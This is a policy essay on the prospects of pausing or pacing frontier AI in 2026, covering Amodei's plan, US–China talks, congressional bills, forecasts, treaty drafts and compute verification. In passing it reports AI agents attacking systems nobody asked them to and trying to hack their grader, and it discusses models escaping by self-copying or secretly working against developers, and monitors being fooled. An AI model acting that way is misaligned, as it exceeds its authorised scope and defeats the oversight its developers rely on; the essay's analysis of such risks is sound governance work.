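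By June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That would be a national power over individual models, and it could keep a particular system off the market without slowing the field as a whole.

A month later, 1,386 employees of the leading companies signed a broader appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and could then become too capable for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

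The signatories wanted governments and companies to have "the option to buy time" but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which makes the request a hedge. Someone who thought the 2023 letter foolish could sign this one without contradiction, which probably helps explain why so many senior people did. Several signatories also said why they could not simply act alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

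### Amodei's three steps

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons why he had become convinced that companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

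His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
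3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Without evaluators, nobody outside a company can tell whether it is keeping a promise to slow down, but evaluators alone do not slow anything down. The second step could lead to either voluntary or mandatory pacing. Even the third step is not a global halt, since Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

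According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought the most feasible agreement between the United States and China was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still.

Amodei argued that slowing from extremely fast progress to somewhat fast progress would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". He compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison only partly supports his case, because a country with slightly fewer missiles than its rival can still deter it, whereas many people in both governments may think that even a small lead in AI will be decisive. Missile silos are also easier to count than experiments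 in a data centre.

The other companies responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

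None of the three endorsements specified a number of weeks, a level of capability or a date. Altman went a little further than the others, promising to admit evaluators and saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The endorsements should have changed the mind of any planner who thought these rivals would never agree in public, but she still had little evidence about how much any of them would slow down, or whether they meant the same thing by slowing down.

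### Objections in Washington and Beijing

On the same Saturday, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, promoted the argument that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was an election trick or a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that protect established companies from competition). The two companies' delays that autumn only partly met his challenge, because they were short.

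President Trump, like Sacks, rejected the calls on the grounds that restrictions would give China an edge. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over China allows, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead.

Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and Chinese companies continue at full speed. If the Americans stop completely, they lose their lead in eight months. If they continue at half speed, they lose it in sixteen. In both cases, they are eight months behind their original schedule when the Chinese companies catch up. The size of the lead therefore limits the total delay, whether the American companies stop or only slow down. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, which would require a longer lead or some slowing by the Chinese companies.

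Amodei proposed to protect the American lead by refusing to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and by cracking down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reports the Chinese reaction in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models.

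Xiang had found a real conflict, although the ministry was treating one executive's essay as if it were White House policy. Chip controls make national pacing easier because they give American companies more room to slow down by themselves. They also make any slowdown look like a plan to contain China, which could make an agreement harder. Amodei could reply that a country short of chips has more to gain from a deal. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger. Someone who wants "a pause" without specifying which kind could easily support a policy that makes the kind she prefers less likely.

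### The summit and the White House Accord

Less than two weeks after the commerce ministry's remarks, Xi Jinping visited Washington. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the meeting as producing few breakthroughs, but both governments confirmed they would set up a channel for AI incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Xi was more measured and said the technology must develop under human control.

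A hotline does not slow AI down, but it could help prevent a misunderstanding after an AI system attacks something across a border, and it gives officials on both sides a reason to know each other. The best-known precedent is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test less than two months later, but they did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

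On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the name Trump now prefers for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the accord, whose premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

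The signatories agreed on four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team should make sure this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess it. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems.

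Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so it is not a form of pacing. It is closest to Amodei's first step. Its outside evaluators could later help check whether the companies are keeping a joint promise to slow down, if they ever make one.

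### The bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders took a much harder line than the White House, and by early September he was campaigning to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing pacing may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others.

In early December, the newsletter *Transformer* counted three major proposals, all of them milder. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law.

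- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

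The power to block a model could delay its release, but the company might keep using it internally to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to mandatory pacing because it deals directly with the growth of capabilities. However, most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be December 2028 if Congress passed it in June 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, the limits would come too late to slow the period that worries Amodei most.

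A law with a shorter delay might do better. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The people asking for compulsory limits in the 2023 debate were mostly outside the leading companies, so a proposal from the head of one of those companies three years later should make a law somewhat more likely, though he wants one that his own company can accept.

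### Whether Amodei changed his mind

In the same November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

On 6 December he seemed to take a different view. The News International quotes him as saying "then yes, we should do it" about a truly global, verifiable pause that included China. He thought such a pause was very unlikely, especially one that lasted, "but we should try". AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) adds that he still opposed a pause by the United States alone.

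He called a pause infeasible in November and very unlikely in December, so his estimate of feasibility hardly changed. His view of whether a pause would be desirable depends on which pause he meant. China's participation would remove his first objection, since no authoritarian state would get ahead if everyone stopped. It would not remove the other two, so he either gave them less weight in December or was thinking in November mainly of a pause that China would ignore. Quoting only one of these statements could make him seem to oppose a pause or to support it.

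Amodei described a global slowdown as more realistic. Democracies would introduce their own controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, and China would limit its AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party's power. This would not require a treaty or much trust, because each side would slow down for its own reasons. But it would be fragile, since either side could speed up again without breaking a promise.

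China's foreign ministry responded on 8 December. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for a global framework "based on broad consensus" and for measures to stop AI getting out of control. She said China wanted "genuine multilateralism", which probably means a process that Washington does not lead. She did not accept or reject a pause.

Mao's tone was friendlier than the commerce ministry's in September, but this may not mean that Chinese policy has changed. The commerce ministry was reacting to an essay that proposed cutting off China's chips, while Mao was answering a question about a pause that would also bind the United States. Both replies are consistent with a government that opposes American restrictions and would like a say in any global rules.

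### The Swift Centre forecast

Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (2026), also published on 8 December, forecasts how much all this activity might delay AI. Macroscopic Ventures, a funder, commissioned the work from expert forecasters at the Swift Centre. TED-AI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the milestone that Lifland and colleagues use.

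The forecasters estimated the chance that deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 or 24 months. They gave separate estimates for pacing required by the US government and for pacing of any kind, including voluntary measures. Together they gave a 19% chance that pacing of any kind would delay TED-AI by a year or more.

The median delay in the pooled forecast is about 4 months. The average is about 8 months because a small chance of a very long delay raises it. A planner should therefore expect a delay of a few months but allow for one of a few years.

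The panel split over whether the US government would cause even one month of delay, with four forecasters putting the chance at 25–30% and four at 55–70%. Those in the lower group tended to expect TED-AI soonest, which makes sense because a government has less time to pass and enforce a law if the technology arrives next year. A one-month delay from pacing of any kind was much easier to reach, and some forecasters thought the companies' existing measures might already have caused one.

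The forecasters disagreed even more about long delays. Their individual estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would grow into a two-year one ranged from 17% to 80%. Multiplying those estimates by the panel's 19% chance of a one-year delay gives a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay.

Much of the forecasters' disagreement was about how fast Chinese companies would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and how likely the two countries were to make a deal. The first question is harder to answer than the eight-month example suggests. If Chinese companies advance partly by imitating American models, they would also slow down once they had less to imitate, and the American lead would last longer.

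The forecasters also noted that persuading every company near the frontier to slow down is harder than persuading one or two. An industry-wide slowdown might need government action, which they thought more likely after AI had caused a catastrophe. They thought state governments were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing, but less able to cause a major delay. Federal pacing would need the support of either the president or the two-thirds of both chambers of Congress required to override a veto.

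Oscar added the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's forecast, which assumes no new slowdown, and the median date for TED-AI became 7 to 9 months later. Pacing could also change which work is worth doing. If it raised the chance that TED-AI arrives after 2028 from about 20% to about 40%, it would roughly double the value of work that won't produce results until then. The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI would otherwise come early or late. Oscar expects pacing to be more likely if TED-AI would come late, because governments would have more time to pass laws.

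Oscar also suspects the panel may have underrated the chance of one pause leading to another. A short delay gives people time to notice the danger and organise, which could help them get a longer delay into law. But a short pause in which nothing visibly goes wrong could instead persuade legislators that they don't need another.

### From a delay to a global pause

The 19% is not the probability of a global pause. Even if China did nothing, a federal law that held American companies back for a year would count towards it, and so would a dozen separate one-month delays. A six-month halt by every country might not count, because it could delay TED-AI by less than a year.

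For anyone who accepts the forecast, 19% is a rough ceiling on the probability of a global halt that delays TED-AI by a year, because a halt is only one of the ways to get such a delay. It is also the one that needs the most people to agree. If halts accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of such delays, the probability would be about 2–5%. Those fractions are guesses, and the panel did not estimate them.

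A planner could estimate the chance of a coordinated global pause from the conditions it requires. Suppose the US government must want a pause, the Chinese government must agree, and both must accept inspections strict enough to verify it. If each condition has a 20% chance and the three are independent, the chance of a pause is 0.8%. But they are not independent, because a serious disaster caused by AI would make all three more likely.

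Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a disaster before TED-AI arrives, and that each condition has a 60% chance of holding if the disaster happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 20% chance on average.

| | Chance of this case | Chance that all three conditions hold | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious AI disaster | 20% | 21.6% | 4.3% |
| No such disaster | 80% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
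| Total | 100% | | 4.4% |

The total is more than five times the first estimate, and almost all of it comes from the case with a disaster. These numbers are invented, and a disaster might instead make two frightened governments blame each other and race harder. But the example shows how someone who judges the odds of a halt from ordinary politics can be right about most possible futures and still greatly underestimate the overall odds.

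### Which versions planners wrote off too early

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down before any law required it. A planner who had ruled out a voluntary slowdown would have missed the chance to influence how the companies used the time. She would still have been right to doubt that they would hold back for a year by choice.

People also gave up too early on short mandatory delays. Half of the Swift Centre's forecasters think the US government is more likely than not to delay TED-AI by at least a month, and the sceptical half put the chance at 25% or more. Even on the sceptics' figures, preparing good rules for such a delay is worth up to a quarter of what the rules would save if it happened. A mandatory delay of a year is much less likely while the president opposes restrictions and American companies lead by only months.

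The chance of a US–China agreement depends heavily on its terms. The two countries have already accepted an incident channel, and neither would give up much by agreeing to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons. A speed limit on AI development remains unlikely in the near future, because Trump does not want to slow American companies down and China is unlikely to accept a limit that comes with tighter controls on its chips. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his opposition matters less if AGI arrives in the 2030s.

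A global halt is still the least likely of the four versions. A credence of about 95% that none will last a year before TED-AI arrives fits the record and the rough estimates above, though 90% or 98% would be just as easy to defend. Even Amodei, who would now support a halt, doubts it could last long. A planner who lists "no pause" as an assumption should say she means a global halt, because the same confidence would be a mistake for the other three versions.

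## Planning with and without a pause

A planner who is 95% sure that no global halt is coming can reasonably write a plan without one. She still has to decide whether to prepare at all for a halt, or for more likely kinds of slowdown. Researchers have published plans for both cases, so she can check how much of each would still be useful if its assumption turned out to be wrong.

### A plan for a company that will not wait

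Marius Hobbhahn wrote *What's the short timeline plan* for an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will accept a delay of three months at most. He assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing, that governments sign no major treaties, and that safety researchers make no great breakthroughs. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 lasted weeks, so three months may overestimate the delay a company would accept.

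Hobbhahn sets two minimum aims. The first is that by the time AI can replace a top researcher, an AI company must be able to stop outsiders from stealing the model and stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. The second is that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be secretly working against its developers. The company would then use that AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and apply the results to its successor.

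Most of the plan improves on what companies already do, such as monitoring their models and testing them for dangerous behaviour. Hobbhahn compares it to fitting brakes to a car without considering airbags or seat belts. He also admits that the plan is inconsistent. He wants companies to accept higher costs to keep their models' reasoning readable, but a company that won't wait more than three months may not pay for that either.

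If governments did arrange a pause, little of this work would be wasted. Companies would still have to guard their models, and a stolen one would be especially valuable to a country that was cheating. But officials would have no way to check what other countries were doing, because Hobbhahn's plan is for companies and leaves out the tools for that.

### Two plans that need an agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

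Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The team imagines that American leaders make only good decisions, while China cheats whenever cheating would benefit it. China still accepts the deal, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The team estimates the governments could locate 98.5% of the chips. They then move the chips to licensed sites where each side can inspect the other's work.

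In Plan A, the two countries let AI improve up to a shared limit, which they raise together. In about 2035 they pause at the level of the best human experts and use AIs of that ability to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. Hobbhahn's company would also use AI of about this ability for safety research, but it would have months to find out whether it could trust the results, while the governments in Plan A would have years.

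*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls relying on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, because early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help. The draft agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt AI progress before such systems exist, potentially for decades, while letting people keep using safe existing AI.

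The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need official approval and monitoring. Nobody may keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The draft also restricts research. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run small enough to escape monitoring could match today's largest legal run. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once, as the transformer did.

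*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, but leaves open which research to forbid. Scher and colleagues expect checking to be somewhat easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so officials could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. This advantage will shrink as AI does more of the research.

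The AI Futures Project is more relaxed about hidden chips. If a country owns ten million chips and inspectors find 98.5% of them, 150,000 remain hidden, more than 9,000 times as many as the Institute's draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, however small their share.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of the country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate depends heavily on slowing algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, then after four years the hidden chips could train a model as capable as the country's whole stock could have trained at the start.

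A reader of the project's announcement objected that Plan A leaves AI researchers free to share their discoveries, which is how most advances in the field have spread. The reader wanted legal penalties for spreading such knowledge. The team replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

### What is left if the assumption fails

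| Plan | What it needs | What is left otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's | A company that will delay by up to three months | If it will wait longer, nearly all the safety work. If it won't wait at all, only the cheaper measures |
| Plan A | A US–China agreement that lasts about ten years | Methods for tracking chips and for getting useful work from untrusted AI, but no extra time |
| The Institute's draft | A halt in every country that could build frontier AI | A couple of years if only the US and China stop, or about six months if only the US does |

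An agreement could also begin and then collapse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons as perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty was to last 15 years, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Six months is too short to build many missile silos, but a country whose data centres are already running could train a new AI model in that time.

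Alexander notes that START and its successor lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine helped end them, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. This is one reason the AI Futures Project wants results within a decade or so. If Plan A collapsed in 2037, countries would resume the race with AI as capable as the best human experts and far more chips than they have today. If the Institute's halt collapsed, they would resume it with weaker AI but have learned less about controlling strong AI.

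People who prefer a long halt reply that the body in charge could allow careful development later, once researchers had shown that it was safe. Plan A includes a longer pause, Plan S, among its alternatives and says it might be better.

A planner can fund preparations before deciding whether the pause should last five years or fifty, because under either plan governments must first find the chips, install monitors and train inspectors.

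### How countries could check each other

Inspectors would need to know what a rival's chips were doing without seeing its commercial or military secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables record what passes between the chips.
2. The owner keeps the records and gives the inspector only a "hash" of each, a short string of characters calculated from it. If the owner later changed a record, its hash would no longer match.
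3. The inspector chooses some records at random, and the owner has to enter them into a secure computing facility.
4. The facility checks whether the work obeyed the rules and reveals only the answer.

Inspectors can catch a good deal of cheating by checking a few records. If 1% of the records came from forbidden work, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. But this doesn't work for chips the inspectors don't know about, so governments would still need satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

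Estimates of how long all this would take vary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) judged that countries could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Separate monitoring devices might take only several months to design and build. New mechanisms inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and replace many of those in use. Plan A estimates one to two years for its own system.

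The work has begun on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to fool the monitors and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo builds these tools and benefits if the field looks promising, so the published failures will be better evidence than Amodo's account of how close the technology is.

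Engineers can't finish this verification work alone. Some tools can check only one claim, such as that a group of chips is running existing models and not training new ones, so Amodo wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government and industry build shared test sites and a fully verifiable data centre.

Governments that wanted a pause before the devices were ready could send inspectors instead. Harack and colleagues think countries could set up human inspections comparatively quickly, but would not want to rely on them alone. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. They expect better devices to let owners use more of their chips for safe purposes with fewer inspections. So a government could start a pause without the devices, but it would probably have to leave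 more chips idle and let in more foreign inspectors.

### How long an agreement could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how long two countries would keep to a pause. Each is tempted to develop AI secretly but is deterred by the risk that the other will find out in time and resume development too. But both keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to catch up, and they have to spend more and more on monitoring to detect it soon enough.

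In the main example, one country starts six months behind the leader. It would need twelve months to catch up if the leader paused, because it learns much of what it knows by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months. Each country gains 1.5 units from the pause, before paying for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Is the pause worth keeping? |
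|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost overtakes the gain just before month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could keep the pause going until about month 32. If it cost twice as much, they would never start. A government that needs two months to act on evidence of cheating can sustain the agreement only until about month 11.

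Gan chose the gains and costs for illustration and does not present the dates as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing what to prepare. Cheaper monitoring, a response that governments have agreed on in advance, and slower growth in chip numbers would all make a pause last longer. So would a verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research, which in the example extends the pause to two to two and a half years. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, so it would need several of these changes.

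Waiting could make an agreement harder to start. If the follower had as many chips as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the main example. Both could afford that much if monitoring cost half as much. American planners who expect China to make many more of its own chips therefore have an extra reason to develop cheap monitoring early.

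### The case against preparing

When GPT-4 was the strongest model, opponents of a pause argued that researchers learn to align AI by testing ideas on real systems and correcting their mistakes. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to study, so they relied on theory, philosophical debate and toy experiments. The opponents thought this work had achieved very little and had spread some mistaken ideas, and they expected a pause to bring those conditions back.

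This argument has weakened as models have improved. If developers stopped in December 2026, researchers could keep studying GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which nobody fully understands. Plan A would give researchers even stronger models before its pause. The argument still has some force against a halt lasting decades, because findings about today's models may not apply to very different ones.

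The opponents also feared a "hardware overhang". If a given sum bought twice as much computing power every two and a half years, it would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. Developers could then use all of it at once, and AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. The opponents assumed that governments would leave chips out of the rules. The newer plans focus on chips, but Plan A lets their number grow enormously, so it depends on both countries continuing to raise the ceiling slowly.

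Another objection was that governments would never get every country to join, and that if only some did, careless researchers would move abroad and other countries would catch up. Gan's model partly supports this. It starts from a deliberately pessimistic assumption, an 80% chance of catastrophe if two countries race. If only the leader caps its monthly risk, the chance rises to 97%, because the cap slows the leader most when AI is most dangerous and lets the rival catch up. But a 12-month pause by the leader lowers it to 29%. In this model, badly designed national rules could be worse than none, but a well-timed pause could help even if the other country doesn't join.

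Some opponents worry most about the power needed to enforce a worldwide ban, which a government might use to create a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Checks that reveal only whether someone broke a rule would give officials less information to abuse, but officials would still have the power to shut down data centres.

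Most of these are objections to pausing, and a person can accept them and still want to prepare for one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI if governments ever choose to. It argues that even people who see no need for a halt should want the option. Frightened governments might demand a pause after a disaster even if no one had prepared, and without good tools they would be more likely to choose the clumsy national version that opponents fear.

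The best argument against preparing for a pause is that people who have the means to pause are more likely to use them, perhaps for the wrong reasons. Planners who think even a well-run pause would do harm should count this against preparing, but those who object mainly to badly run pauses should probably help build better tools for running one.

### What to keep ready

The costs in this table are rough judgements, as are the restart times for everything except verification.

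| Hedge | Cost | Time to restart | Slowdown in which it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification technology | High | One to two years for Plan A's system, perhaps five for reliable rules on all data centres | An agreement between governments |
| Treaty drafts | Very low | Weeks, if the drafters are still available | An agreement between governments |
| Advocacy | Moderate | Months for a public campaign, years for officials' trust | Any slowdown that governments require |
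| Research that needs more time | Moderate to high | About five years for a small specialist field | Any long delay |

Verification technology is the most important hedge for a planner to keep. If a global halt happens, it will probably be after AI causes a disaster, and governments might then be willing to agree to one for only a few months. If verification devices take 18 months to develop and governments lose interest after six, engineers who start from scratch after the disaster will be only a third of the way done.

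A treaty draft can be kept until it is needed, but it goes out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote theirs to stop AI before it could automate much of AI research. Once such a system exists, they say, governments must control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones. By October 2026, METR thought AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably, so the draft may need stricter terms less than a year after it was written. A few people have to be paid to keep it current.

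Advocacy mainly affects whether a pause happens, while the other hedges affect how well governments and researchers use one. Advocates need time to earn officials' trust, and officials in a crisis are more likely to call someone they already know.

Research that takes years is useful in any long delay, whoever causes it. Oscar estimates that pacing could double the value of such work, which is enough to change some funding decisions. Suppose a project costs 1 unit and would save 4 if TED-AI arrived after 2028. Without pacing, the chance of that is 20%, so the project saves 0.8 units on average and a funder should drop it. If pacing raises the chance to 40%, the average saving is 1.6 units and she should keep it.

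Such research may also be useful without a pause. Vladimir_Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a very incomplete research programme could give later AI researchers a direction to follow. This is plausible for mathematical work, where the AI's answers are easier to check. The argument is less reassuring if nobody is left who can tell whether the AI has understood the problem.

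The earlier budget model gives a rough idea of how much to spend in total. A planner divides 100 units between preparing for a particular slowdown and preparing for a future without it. The first two rows use the Swift Centre's 19% chance of a year's delay from any kind of pacing. The last row uses 45%, midway between the forecasters' two camps on the chance that the US government causes a one-month delay. The 5% and the stakes are illustrative.

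| Slowdown | Probability | Stakes, compared with a future without it | Units to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's delay from pacing of any kind | 19% | Equal | 13 |
| A year's delay from pacing of any kind | 19% | Three times as high | 40 |
| A global halt | 5% | Equal | 0 |
| A global halt | 5% | Three times as high | 6 |
| A one-month delay by the US government | 45% | One fifth | 7 |

The stakes matter as much as the probability, and there are reasons to think they are high and reasons to think they are low. Verification could decide whether a pause is possible, and few people are working on it, so early money may do unusual good. But if a pause lasts for years, governments and researchers will have time to do much of the other work during it. This favours spending on what countries would need in the first few months of a pause, which again is verification.

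A planner who ignores the differences between slowdowns can make two mistakes. If she uses the 19% to decide how much to allocate to a global halt, she may put 13 units into work that should get 6 or none. If she uses the 5% for everything, she may close a long research project that would have benefited from a year's delay imposed by an American law without a treaty.

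## Assumptions that planners help to make true

A 5% chance of a global halt is a forecast of what governments will do, and governments, unlike the weather, respond to what people ask of them. Suppose the head teacher also needs twelve parents to help with the races, and thinks it unlikely that so many will volunteer. If she therefore doesn't write to them, hardly anyone will come, and her forecast will look correct.

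Whether deep learning can produce AGI depends on facts about neural networks, not on anyone's opinion. Planners have some influence over how fast AI improves and when AGI arrives, since companies and governments can slow development. Whether rivals keep racing and whether governments agree to a pause depend almost entirely on the choices of people who are watching each other.

### Why the threshold fails

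The threshold formula treats the planner's credence as fixed. This is right for a stock of treaty drafts, which are useful only if governments start to negotiate, but wrong for a campaign to get governments to negotiate. If an agreement is worth V and a campaign raises its probability from p to p + d, the campaign is worth dV, whatever p was.

Suppose the campaign costs 1 unit and raises the chance of an agreement from 5% to 6%. Its expected benefit is 1% of the agreement's value, so it is worth running if the agreement is worth more than 100 units. The same is true if the chance rises from 50% to 51%, or from 0.5% to 1.5%. Someone who opposes the campaign because there is a 95% chance of no agreement has left out how much the campaign would change that chance.

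Some work both prepares for an agreement and makes one more likely. Cheap verification would make a pause work better, and might also make governments more willing to accept one. Suppose developing it costs 1 unit and raises the value of an agreement from 100 units to 110. If the probability of an agreement stays at 5%, the work is worth 0.5 units and the planner should drop it. If the work also raises the probability to 6%, it is worth 1.6 units (6% of 110 minus 5% of 100) and she should keep it.

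A low starting chance still matters indirectly, because low probabilities are often hard to raise. A campaign that doubled the odds of an agreement would raise a 50% chance to 67% and a 5% chance to 9.5%, but a 0.1% chance only to 0.2%.

### When expectations decide

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses a simple game to show how a race can depend on what each side expects. Two players decide whether to build advanced AI, which costs 1 unit. If either builds it, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything they have, worth 10 units each. If they survive, a player who built alone takes the other's 10 units. The table gives one player's average result.

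| | The rival builds | The rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| The player builds | −6 | −1 |
| The player does not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. A player who is unsure what the rival will do should build if they think the chance that the rival will build is above 20%. So if both players put that chance at 10%, neither will build. If both put it at 30%, both will build, and each will think their fear of the other was justified.

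With these payoffs, a player's expectations about the rival matter only if the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, the player should build whatever the rival does, and above it, the player should never build. Grace made the numbers up, and 10 units is a very small loss for human extinction. If each player lost 100 units from destruction, copying the rival would be the best policy at any risk from about 8% to 90%.

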